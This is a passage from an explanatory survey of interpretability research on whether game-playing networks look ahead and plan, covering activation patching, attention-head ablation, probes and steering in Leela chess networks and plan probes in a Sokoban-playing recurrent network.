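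In most puzzles, though, removing the connection had a smaller effect, so other heads may carry similar information. L12H12 also behaves differently in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the player's first move. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights then did more damage than zeroing the single connection, and Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may have another function in these puzzles.

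Cruz divided the puzzles into narrower groups and found that L12H12 mattered most when the opponent immediately captures the piece that moved and the player's next move lands on a different square. Patching the head in these puzzles lowered the log odds by 0.73. When the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, no single head had a strong effect. The large share of sacrifices therefore makes L12H12 look more important than it would in a more typical set of puzzles.

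Looking ahead to the rook move also requires working out what the rook would do once it reached h4. Jenner and colleagues found heads that could help with this because their attention follows the way a particular piece moves. In a knight head, for example, each square attends mainly to squares a knight's move away. By inspecting attention patterns by hand, they identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread across the layers. They left out the other pieces for practical reasons:

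- their puzzles contained too few king moves to study king heads properly;
- pawns capture differently from how they move, and different heads seemed to handle the two;
- there were at most a handful of queen heads, perhaps because the network combines rook and bishop heads for queens.

To test whether Leela uses these heads to analyse a future move, the researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square, but only in heads matching the piece that would make the move. In the knight puzzle, they would block information leaving h4 in every rook head, except to d4, where the rook starts, so that the network could still represent the rook move but not its consequences.

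The knight puzzle only illustrates the procedure, because it ends in checkmate on the third move. Jenner and colleagues ran the actual test on puzzles with longer principal variations, which left something to analyse after the third move. In 60% of these puzzles, the procedure lowered the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces or information from a random square had little effect.

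These controls make general damage an unlikely explanation. This ablation also affects a much larger share of puzzles than the L12H12 ablation, but it is less specific because it removes many connections at once. The same heads probably also perform simpler computations, such as which pieces currently attack which squares.

Similar components appear in a newer Leela network. Earlier work on look-ahead had concentrated on particular attention heads. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead replaced the network's MLPs with transcoders and its attention with a comparable approximation. One of the resulting features activates on squares that the player's bishop can reach. Lin and colleagues checked it against the rules of chess and found that 98.7% of its activations were on such squares. The feature describes moves available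 in the current position, so it isn't evidence of look-ahead by itself, but a network could use the same information to follow a line of play.

Jenner and colleagues repeated their experiments on the value head and found broadly the same pattern. For example, disabling L12H12 lowered the predicted log odds of winning by 0.49. They had expected this because the value head and the policy network share almost all of their computation. The result means that information about the future move affects Leela's evaluation of the position as well as its choice of move.

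### Reading the third move with a probe

The interventions show that the third move's landing square matters, but not that its activations identify the move. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to test this. They modelled it on L12H12, which compares the activations at two squares to decide how much information to pass between them. Let t₁ be the first move's landing square, which they take from Leela's output, and t₃ the third move's landing square. The probe gives each square y the probability

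Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y(h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c)

Here h_y and h_t₁ are the activations at the two squares, U and V are learned matrices that each reduce a square's 768 activations to 32 numbers, and c is a learned offset. The probe multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, so a square scores high when the lists match well. The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in each square's activations separately.

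In the knight puzzle, the probe compares g6 with every square on the board and should give h4 the highest score. A second probe of the same form then starts from h4 and should give the highest score to d4, the square the rook comes from.

Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy in predicting the third move's landing square mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked after layer 12 at the 92% reported earlier. On a randomly initialized copy of Leela, the probe reached only 15%. This comparison is especially important because U and V contain about 49,000 numbers, far more than the 160 weights in the smallest Sokoban probes. Random guessing would be right less than 2% of the time, so some of the random copy's 15% may come from information about the board that remains in its activations and that the probe can learn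 to use.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the probing experiment with their own set of 23,601 puzzles, selected by the same criteria, and reached 90% accuracy. They used the original version of Leela, which receives earlier positions as input, so the result doesn't depend on the extra training that Jenner and colleagues gave the network.

The high accuracy depends partly on the choice of puzzles. Leela had solved all of them, and the opponent nearly always had one obvious reply. In a quiet position with several reasonable replies, there may be no single third move for a probe to predict.

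The probe also isn't directly connected to the interventions. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the direction found by the probe often ruins Leela's play, but that other changes of similar size do too. The team had no experiment in which adding such a direction changed Leela's move. Such steering would have been stronger evidence that Leela uses the information in the form in which the probe finds it.

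### Could Leela have learned long patterns instead?

A commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues argued that the results don't require look-ahead. A network might learn that knight to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. It would then learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4. Such a network would also need information about h4, so patching that square would hurt its performance too.

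According to the commenter, the difference would appear in combinations missing from the training data. Suppose no training game had included a bishop blocking this mate. A network that follows the line of play could still apply its general knowledge of bishop moves and find that the mate fails, while one that relies on a learned pattern would have no basis for treating this position as an exception.

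Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary. A network could learn the pattern only for these exact squares, for a mirrored board as well, for any rook mate that a bishop can block, or for traps against a queen as well as a king. Each step is more general, until the mechanism resembles an algorithm for examining future moves. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, citing mainly the attention heads, which seem to perform the same function in a wide range of positions.

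The attention heads are the best evidence against a purely memorized pattern. L12H12 connects the landing squares of the first and third moves wherever they are on the board, and the rook heads matter specifically when the future move is a rook move. The probe also supports this, because one pair of matrices works for all the puzzles. It seems fair to call this look-ahead in the sense used here, since the network computes a specific future move and uses it to choose the present one. It is unknown how well the mechanism would handle combinations unlike any in training.

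The commenter proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether a position leads to a forced checkmate, with one type of combination removed from the checkmate examples only. If the network looks ahead, it should still recognize those mates by following the moves it has learned to predict. Jenner expected the network to succeed if the missing type was narrow, but was unsure about a broad one, such as every checkmate on the back rank. Even success would be hard to interpret, because the two predictions might share most of their computation.

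Jenner and colleagues don't know what algorithm produces these results. As Jenner explained to Filan, Leela might start from a promising checkmate and find a move that prepares for it, or it might go through its possible moves and evaluate the best follow-up to each. The experiments don't distinguish between these. They also follow only one line of play per puzzle. Leela could examine one promising line and, if it fails, fall back on a safe move without comparing alternatives, which would be look-ahead but not search. Later studies of the same network have examined longer lines, alternative moves, and puzzles that the network solves in its middle layers but then answers wrongly.

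All three lines of evidence also depend on knowing the right answer in advance, because the principal variation determines which square to patch, which connection to remove and which move the probe should predict. In chess, a stronger engine can supply that variation. For a network that works on real-world problems, researchers may not have any example where they know what future the network is computing, or why it gave a particular output.

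Even in chess, finding a future move represented inside the network doesn't reveal what the network is optimizing for. Jenner doubted that the study could have shown whether Leela was optimizing for winning or for some other objective that usually leads to winning.

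## Does Leela compare several lines of play, and does look-ahead decide its move?

The experiments by Jenner and colleagues did not establish whether Leela compares several lines of play. They also covered only puzzles that Leela solves, so they couldn't show whether it sometimes computes the right continuation and then plays a different move.

### Longer lines

How far Leela looks ahead depends heavily on the kind of puzzle. Cruz sorts puzzles by the squares on which pieces land, numbering each new square in order. In the knight puzzle, the knight lands on g6, the pawn captures it there and the rook goes to h4, so the puzzle has type 112. If Black's reply had landed on another square, the type would have been 123. In a longer puzzle of type 11223, the opponent captures a sacrificed piece on square 1 and then another on square 2, and the player's next move lands on square 3.

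Patching the landing square of the fifth move strongly lowered the log odds of the correct first move in puzzles of type 11223 and moderately lowered them in type 11234. The effect was barely visible in type 11233, where the fifth move captures the piece the opponent has just moved. Patching the third move's landing square showed the same pattern, with the largest effect in type 112, a smaller one in 123 and the smallest in 122. The effect seems to depend on how the landing squares of three consecutive moves relate to each other, wherever those moves come in the line.

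The attention head L12H12 largely fits this rule too. In puzzles of type 11223, it carries information from the fifth move's landing square directly to the landing squares of the first and third moves. If Leela had memorized separate patterns for each depth, the same relation between squares would be unlikely to matter at every depth. But puzzle types 12334 and 12344 don't fit the rule, and Cruz drew it from the same results it describes.

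The seventh move, the player's fourth turn, seems close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead. Cruz collected 2,200 puzzles of this length and had to relax the difficulty filter to find that many. Patching the seventh move's landing square had a small effect in most of them. A probe could predict that square only slightly better from Leela's activations than from those of a random network.

Leela also seems to use partly different mechanisms when a checkmate is near. Head L12H12 matters more in lines that end in mate, while L12H17, in the same layer, matters more in lines that don't. So the network may have several overlapping look-ahead procedures that work over different distances, rather than a single one.

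### Two lines at once

To test whether Leela considers more than one line of play, Cruz selected Lichess puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. After each of these moves, Leela also had to give one reply a probability of at least 70%, and then one follow-up at least 70%. One of the two lines had to be the puzzle's solution, and the first and third moves of both lines had to land on four different squares. Cruz also excluded checkmates because Leela processes them differently. This left 609 of about 4 million puzzles.

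Cruz then patched one square at a time, using altered boards that made the first moves of both lines, A and B, worse. Patching the landing square of B's first move consistently raised the log odds of A's first move, and vice versa. More importantly, patching the landing square of B's *third* move often raised the log odds of A's first move too. Cruz describes this as Leela often picking the other line, but a shift in odds needn't change the top move. The shifts are also small, and Cruz reports them for four types of puzzle, with only 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles.

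Part of the effect is automatic, because the probabilities of all legal moves add up to 1 and lowering one raises the rest. Suppose two moves have 45% each and the other moves share 10%. If patching halves the weight of one of the two before the network rescales its probabilities, the other rises to 58%, even though its own weight hasn't changed. A's gain therefore doesn't show that Leela re-examined A. But the fact that damaging B's third move had any effect does suggest that Leela was using a future move from B as well as from A.

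Ablating L12H12 gave a similar result. Within each line, the head carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, but it carried little between lines. In some positions that Cruz constructed by hand, where two different first moves both led to mate, the head also connected the third move of one line with the first move of the other.

Search, as defined here, requires several candidate lines and a comparison between them. In these positions Leela appears to use future moves from two lines, and its final probabilities depend on both, so I think it meets the definition in a minimal form.

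The comparison may be only the rescaling of scores that every policy network performs. Nobody has shown that Leela compares different replies by the opponent, as minimax does, and Cruz selected only positions with one expected reply. Cruz also leaves open whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

### Separate pathways for rival moves

Lin and colleagues studied the extent to which BT4, a newer Leela network, computes its scores for rival moves separately. BT4 also has 15 layers but is wider, with 1,024 activations per square. In each layer, their replacements for the MLP and for attention each have 16,384 features, 30 of which are active on any one square.

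For a given move, they remove each active feature in turn and measure how much the move's probability changes. The features with the largest effects form the move's pathway. They then compare the pathways of BT4's two most likely moves, keeping the 100 most influential features V₁ and V₂ of each:

overlap = |V₁ ∩ V₂| / |V₁ ∪ V₂|

The overlap between the two sets is the number of features in both divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 7.05%, or about 13 shared features per set of 100, compared with 0.17% for random sets. When BT4 strongly favoured one move, the overlap fell to 1.63%, or about three features. It rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square.

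Lin and colleagues calculate two other measures, both causal, by removing an earlier feature and recording the proportion by which a later one changes. The average within one pathway is its cohesion, and the average between the pathways of two moves is their coupling. In positions where BT4 strongly favoured one move, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling was 1.8%.

Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 reasons about candidate moves in parallel. Their measurements are better evidence that it processes the moves in parallel than that it reasons about them. Leela's output scores each move from the activations at its starting and landing squares, so moves between different squares should depend on different features even without search. A network that scored each move with separate heuristics could produce equally separate pathways. To show search, the pathways would also have to contain future moves,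 which these measures don't test. One of the positions that Lin and colleagues traced does show the kind of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found.

### A mate in one that comes second

Lin and colleagues look most closely at a position that BT4 gets wrong. White can checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, but gives 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% to another queen capture. Such failures are rare, since BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without search.

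Several parts of the computation work correctly. White's queen is safe on h7 because a bishop on d3 guards that square, and three attention features carry this information from d3 to h7. Blocking that connection in all three lowered the probability of the mate from 28.8% to 23.4%. Another feature marks squares that a black rook defends and is inactive on h7, which no black rook defends. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation onto h7, as if the rook guarded the pawn there, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%.

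BT4 underrates the mate because of White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in it. Without that pawn, BT4 gives the mate a probability of 91.7%. Removing only the feature that detects the pawn raises the probability to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn leads BT4 to give too much weight to defence. They found features later in the network that fit this account, including one for queen exchanges that weakens by 37% when they remove the pawn feature. But steering against the queen-exchange feature directly raised the probability of the mate by only 3.6%, so the explanation remains incomplete.

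### Reading a move choice at every layer

Sandmann and colleagues looked systematically for positions where the network computes the right move and then plays another, since a single position can't show how often this happens. They studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues and adapted the logit lens, a method that reads a provisional answer from the middle of a network.

Each layer of a transformer adds its results to the activations it receives, so the activations keep roughly the same format from layer to layer. To read Leela's choice after layer 8, for example, Sandmann and colleagues replace everything the later layers would add with zeros. They keep the steps that rescale the activations, because Leela's output layer needs rescaled activations, and pass the result to that layer as usual. This gives a probability for every legal move after each layer. They train nothing new, so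 the method can't learn to imitate the final answer.

To test whether the readings were meaningful, Sandmann and colleagues ran chess games between the moves chosen at different layers of Leela (numbered 0 to 14). The rating was 351 for moves read from the input alone, 993 after layer 5, 1,117 after layer 11, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. Playing strength rises slowly through the middle of the network and then quickly in the last few layers.

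Leela's preferred move can change several times from layer to layer. In one puzzle that it solves, the winning move is a knight sacrifice on g3. The sacrifice ranks first at layer 6 but falls behind a losing queen check at layers 9 and 10. A rook move leads at layer 12, and the sacrifice ends up first with a probability of 87.5%.

### Solutions that disappear

In other puzzles, the correct move ranks first at some layer but not at the last one. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves were on the board, to make sure it could finish the line.

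In one of their examples, a rook captures on g4 and wins material. This move has a probability of 88.0% after layer 10 but only 12.1% in the output, where a different rook move leads with 40.4%. The chess engine Stockfish rates the position after that move as about even.

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct line involves a sacrifice. In 68.3%, Leela replaces the correct move with a quiet one, meaning neither a capture nor a check. The correct line ends in checkmate in 45.6% of the puzzles, and about half of these are mates in two.

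Leela may not have really solved these puzzles partway through the network. The early layers favour captures and checks. More than three quarters of the correct moves are captures, and a similar share are checks, so this heuristic would sometimes find the right move by luck. In one of the puzzles, a mate in two, the winning queen capture on f1 already has a probability of 45.7% after layer 0, which is very early for look-ahead. The probability reaches 88.3% after layer 12 and drops to 5.8% in the output.

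Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier tests for look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square again had a much larger effect than patching most other squares. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In the queen example, cutting only the connection in L12H12 between the third and first moves reduced the correct move's remaining probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

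They counted look-ahead as present when patching the third move's landing square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. By this standard, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could test. This doesn't show that the intermediate solution depended on look-ahead, so they tested that separately on the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the connection in head L12H12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. Cutting a similar connection in head L13H3 as well raised this to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% when they cut the strongest other connection in each head.

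These figures are lower bounds, because information about future moves may also pass through other pathways. They show that look-ahead supported the correct move in a large share of the forgotten puzzles. In the rest, a tendency to capture and give check may have been enough.

The value head seems to offer further evidence, but only about positions after a move has been played. Sandmann and colleagues ran the network again on the position after the correct move and on the position after the move Leela chose. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives the player a better chance of winning after the correct move. In the original position, it gives an average of 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. After the correct move, the chance of a win rises to 75.6%. Leela can therefore recognize the win once the move is on the board, but neither its earlier evaluation nor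 its choice of move reflects that win.

### A preference for safe play

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still came first after the attention step of the last layer. Only the last MLP remained, so it must have displaced the move. To find out what changes in the late layers, Sandmann and colleagues used the scoring terms of an old version of Stockfish, which measure things like king safety and threats. For each layer ℓ and each term c, they calculated

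Δc = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · [c(s_m) − c(s)]

Here s is the current position, s_m is the position after move m, and π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives that move. A high Δc for king safety means the layer favours moves that make the player's king safer. Across 10,000 ordinary positions, the early and middle layers favoured attacking moves. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the king and reduced the opponent's threats.

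This shift might accompany the forgotten solutions without causing them, so Sandmann and colleagues steered against it. They calculated which direction in the activations most increases Leela's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats, then subtracted that direction after layer 13. Leela then found 71.7% of the forgotten solutions. They had chosen the direction and strength without using these puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had solved before. Random directions helped far less.

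The result is good evidence that a preference for safety suppresses these moves, but weaker evidence that steering uncovers what look-ahead had found, because puzzles reward aggressive play in general. Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it can't have worked only by restoring answers from earlier layers. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether steering merely promotes captures, checks and sacrifices. Steering did tend to work better with scoring terms that track such moves, but this explained only part of the effect.

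### Is the training target to blame?

Leela learns to match the results of a search, but this probably doesn't explain why it loses these solutions, because the search rarely favours the safe move. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. In 77.5% of cases, the network's prediction after layer 13 was closer to the search result than its final output was.

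The last layer is still useful overall. Without it, Leela finds the first move in only 76.7% of the puzzles it normally solves, and its rating drops by about 600 points. Playing safe is usually right, and these positions probably never occurred in training. Training can therefore keep a preference for safe moves that lowers the average loss, even though it gives the wrong answer in rare positions.

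A network that fails a test of planning may still plan internally. When Leela missed a mate in two, look-ahead inside the network often still supported the right move, and a small change to the activations was enough to make Leela choose it.

A researcher who knew only about the look-ahead mechanism would have wrongly expected Leela to play the sacrifice in many of these positions. Predicting the actual move requires also knowing what competes with look-ahead and how strongly. Sandmann and colleagues haven't worked out how the last layer implements its preference for safety. They found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks but tested the causes in only one.

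When Leela plays as a full engine, its search program corrects most of these errors. The engine finds the first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when limited to examining 8 positions, and in 99.1% when limited to 2,048. A network without a search program does not get this correction.

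## How was a plan found inside a network that plays Sokoban?

In the Leela experiments, researchers looked for one or two future moves at a time and needed a puzzle's solution to know where to look. In a network that plays Sokoban, researchers could read an intended route for every box at once. They compared these routes with what the network did next, so they didn't need to know the best solution.

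In Sokoban, a player walks around walls on an 8-by-8 grid. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. Because the player can't pull boxes, pushing one into a corner that isn't a target loses the level. A less obvious mistake is to push a box onto a target at the entrance to a corridor when another box is at the far end. This earns a point straight away but stops the player from reaching the other box. A player that takes every point as soon as it can will therefore fail some levels.

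### A network trained to act

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues asked whether a network could learn to plan without a built-in planner. Earlier systems had usually combined a model of the game with a planning algorithm, or had a structure that imitated one, such as a search tree. Guez and colleagues built their network, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), using only standard components.

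A ConvLSTM is a layer with a memory laid out like the board. The version that Bush and colleagues studied has three of these layers, each with 32 memory activations for every square. A layer updates the activations at a square using those at that square and its eight neighbours, together with the current board, and applies the same weights at every square. It also receives a summary of the whole board, which lets some information travel faster than one square at a time.

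The network runs its three layers in order and repeats the whole stack three times before each move. Each repetition is called a tick. If s is the memory and x the encoded board, the update for move t is

s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, x_t), x_t), x_t)

The function f stands for one pass through the three layers. The network makes three passes per move, so it gets nine layers of computation. Because its memory carries over, the network can also continue an unfinished computation on the next move.

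Guez and colleagues trained this network by reinforcement learning, so it learned to act, not to predict. Besides choosing a move, it estimates v, the total reward it will collect from here on, with later rewards counting for less. If the reward g that follows is higher than v, training makes the chosen move a more likely in similar situations, and if g is lower, less likely:

change in weights ∝ (g − v) ∇ log π(a)

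Here π(a) is the probability the network gave to the move, and ∇ log π(a) is the change in the weights that raises that probability fastest. The network never has to predict the next board, and its estimate v predicts only its own reward.

The Sokoban results are limited evidence about predictors because the DRC is rewarded for solving levels, so foresight directly increases its reward. Foresight helps Leela's policy network only where it helps the network match the result of a search. Guez and colleagues also trained the DRC architecture to imitate an expert's moves, but they only compared how accurately smaller and larger versions did this on new levels.

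### Extra time and pacing

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. They expected a planner to cope with unfamiliar levels, to learn from relatively few training levels, and to do better with more time. The DRC solved 99% of unseen levels of ordinary difficulty, compared with 84% for a system with an explicit learned model of the game. The DRC was trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven.

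Researchers tested whether the network played better with more time to compute. They used harder levels, which a simpler version of the network had failed ten times in a row, and made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start while the network kept computing. This raised the success rate by about 5%. The extra time did not help a network whose memory wasn't laid out like the board.

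In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and studied why the extra time helps. Six extra steps raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. On the levels it solved only with these steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about the study, describes the network as greedy by default.

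They also noticed that the player sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box. This looks like a flaw, since every step costs points. But Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network has learned to pace because it gains time to compute before it does anything irreversible. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels and tested this explanation in several ways:

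- Most cycles began within the first five steps of a level, when a mistake can still ruin everything.
- Forcing the player to stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles.
- When the player was about to walk in a circle, they made it stand still for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more.
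- They trained new networks that could choose to wait, and made waiting cheaper than walking. The cheaper it was, the more these networks waited, while the total number of steps spent waiting or walking in circles stayed roughly the same.

The retraining experiment is the most convincing, because changing the penalties shouldn't turn accidental cycles into waiting. Some cycles are probably accidental, though, since a quarter of the early ones remained after the forced pause.

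It is less clear whether the network deliberately walks in cycles to gain time. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether the player was in a cycle, and it did poorly. Training may simply have reinforced walking around when the network doesn't yet rate any push highly enough. Either way, the behaviour suggests that something useful develops inside the network during those steps.

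### Reading the plan square by square

Before Bush and colleagues could look for a plan, they had to guess what form it would take. What happens to a square in Sokoban depends mostly on its neighbours, and the network's memory has a place for every square, so they guessed that the network stores its plan as labels on each square. They looked for two kinds of label. One gives the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, and the other gives the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never".

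They obtained the correct labels by letting the network play and recording what it did in the rest of the level. After training, their network solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They trained the probes on 3,000 played levels and tested them on 1,000 others.

Most squares carry the label "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision P (how many of the probe's "left" answers are correct) with recall R (how many of the true "left" squares it finds):

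F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

They calculated this for each of the five answers and averaged the results. The smallest probes, given only the 32 activations at one square, scored between 0.87 and 0.93 for box pushes, depending on the layer, and between 0.80 and 0.86 for the player's steps. Probes given only the contents of that square of the board scored 0.25 for box pushes and 0.23 for steps.

This baseline is easy to beat because a single square of the board gives almost no information about where a box will go. A probe that reads a 3 by 3 patch is a fairer comparison. With this probe, the score for box pushes from the raw board rises to 0.52, while the best score from the activations rises only from 0.93 to 0.95. So the network has already gathered the relevant information from the rest of the board and stored it in the activations at the square it concerns.

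When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded labels as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. Arrows were sometimes missing or wrong, more often in the player's path than in the boxes' routes. Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes on the hardest set of levels and predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. In the chess puzzles, by contrast, evidence of look-ahead became faint at the seventh move.

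The network apparently stores its plan as something closer to a map with arrows on it than a list of moves. The arrows along one route imply an order, but where routes cross, the map doesn't show which one the player will follow first. Bush and colleagues also tried to read the player's next ten actions directly, using probes that took a whole layer as input and had 10,240 weights, but these did only slightly better than probes on the raw board.

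### Plans that change

A map of arrows could still come from a single quick guess. To see how the plan develops, Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. They read the plan after each tick. The F1 score rose with the number of ticks, so the plan increasingly matched what the network later did.

Taufeeque and colleagues saw the same during pacing. When the player began to walk in a circle, the decoded plan scored 51%, compared with 68% at similar times in other levels. The plan then improved by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 when the player wasn't circling. So the player paces when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster while it paces.

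However, these scores measure agreement with later behaviour, so they would also rise if the network gradually settled on a bad route. Bush and colleagues therefore designed levels with the trap described earlier, a target at the entrance to a corridor and another box at the far end, making 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths. The network needed no extra time to solve at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors, but it needed three extra steps to do so with the longest.

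That alone could reflect the time information takes to travel along the corridor. The decoded plans are more informative. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan at first is to push the nearest box onto the target. Over the following ticks, the planned path extends backward from the far end of the corridor. When it reaches the entrance, the plan changes to pushing the nearest box out of the way.

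Bush and colleagues found similar revisions in other levels that they built by hand. In one, the network first plans to push a box down a short corridor, which would cut the player off from another box, and then switches to a longer route. In another, it plans to push two boxes to the same target and then sends one of them elsewhere. They also added or removed walls during play. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the network found a way around it in all five examples shown. When removing a wall opened a shortcut, the network used it in three of five examples and kept to its old route in the other two. They suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops improving them.

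The network draws routes even on boards from which the researchers have removed the player. It seems to connect boxes with targets wherever they appear.

### Making the network take the longer route

If the arrows are a plan that the network uses, changing them should change its behaviour. Each of a probe's five answers corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. Bush and colleagues steered the network by adding these directions to its memory at chosen squares.

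The researchers built one set of levels in which the player can reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another in which one box can reach its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. They added the direction for "never" to the network's activations at the squares of the short route for as long as the level was being played. At the start of the long route, they added the direction for moving along it, until the player or the box had set off that way. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

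They tested 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, and repeated every test with random directions of similar size. The table gives the average success rates.

| Layer changed | Player's path, probe directions | Player's path, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
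| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly well. For the player's path, their success rates had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across repetitions, so some random directions must have diverted the player quite often. Merely disturbing the memory along the short path may be enough to make the network avoid it. The result for boxes was clearest in the third layer, where random directions almost never worked. In the first layer, the advantage over random directions was modest.

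Another experiment is harder to explain as a mere disturbance of the network. Bush and colleagues took 200 corridor levels that the network never solved without extra time. At the corridor entrance, they added the direction for stepping onto the target, as if the planned path had already grown back that far. The network then solved levels it would otherwise have failed. Adding the direction for pushing the nearest box out of the way also worked in some layers, though in the second layer it did no better than random directions.

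Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, using difficult standard levels instead of hand-built ones. They changed a single step of the plan and checked whether the network followed the new direction. It did so in 49.3% of cases on average for boxes but in only 7.1% for the player, which seems to contradict the 90 to 99% that Bush and colleagues report.

Much of the difference probably comes from the levels. In the hand-built levels, both paths lead the player to the same boxes, so the choice between them hardly affects the rest of the plan. In a difficult level, the player usually has to stand in a particular place to make the next push. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from further tests that the network prioritizes the planned box moves and uses the player's planned steps as secondary guidance.

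Some attempts to change box moves also failed, mainly when the change would get a box stuck. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if the box followed any of them without getting stuck, the success rate for boxes rose to 82.5%. When they stopped intervening, the network usually replaced the inferior plan with a better one. So the stored plan influences the network's moves, but the network keeps recalculating it.

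### When the plan appears in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved with five extra steps. Copies with more readable plans also gained more from the extra steps. The ability to improve a plan during these extra steps appeared at about the same stage of training.

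We would expect this if the network uses extra time to work on its plan. It is weaker evidence than the interventions, because a network learns many things early in training and they all improve together.

Bush and colleagues found similar evidence of planning in a ResNet they trained, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the DRC's repeated ticks. A ResNet is a common kind of network that passes the board through a fixed series of layers and keeps no memory between moves. Probe accuracy rose until about the tenth of its 24 blocks for the boxes' routes and about the sixteenth for the player's path. Adding the probe directions also changed the network's choice of route, most reliably in the first block. This network has to build its plan within one forward pass, as Leela does, but like the DRC, it learned from rewards.

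### Does this count as planning?

Bush and colleagues count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by their consequences and acts on them. The probes, which were scored on a thousand test levels and compared with the raw board, are good evidence that the DRC forms plans. The interventions are good evidence that it acts on them, especially for boxes, where the two teams got similar results by different methods.

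The network may evaluate its plans, but this is less certain. Bush and colleagues call their evidence for it qualitative. It consists mainly of drawings of the decoded plans, about five for each kind of revision, in levels they designed to make the plans easy to see. They don't report how often the network revises a bad plan in ordinary levels.

Some of the revisions might involve little evaluation. A network could abandon a blocked route just by learning to erase any arrow that points into a wall. The corridor levels are better evidence of evaluation because no wall blocks the tempting push. The push is bad only because of what the player will need to do later, and the plan changes just when the path from the far end reaches the entrance.

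Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the network scores alternative plans and picks the best, but found none. Their probes could recover the network's estimate of its total future reward, but not a separate value for each possible plan. The time the network needed for a level was only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense, although it might do so in a way their probes missed.

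The DRC clearly looks ahead, and I think the corridor levels make it reasonable to say that it plans. It may well do this by repeatedly repairing one plan, without comparing several. Drawings of decoded plans can't settle this because they show that a route has disappeared but not what removed it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, therefore examined the network's weights and found a mechanism that deletes the last steps of a route when it runs into an obstacle.

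## What algorithm does the Sokoban network use to build its plan?

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) recovered a large part of the Sokoban network's planning algorithm by examining its weights. They reported this in *Interpreting learned search*, the first version of their paper on path channels. The network was the DRC they had earlier studied with probes.

### Path channels

Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The values of one of these numbers across the whole board form a map called a channel, so the network has 96 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues watched every channel while the network played, guessed what each one represents, and tested their guesses.

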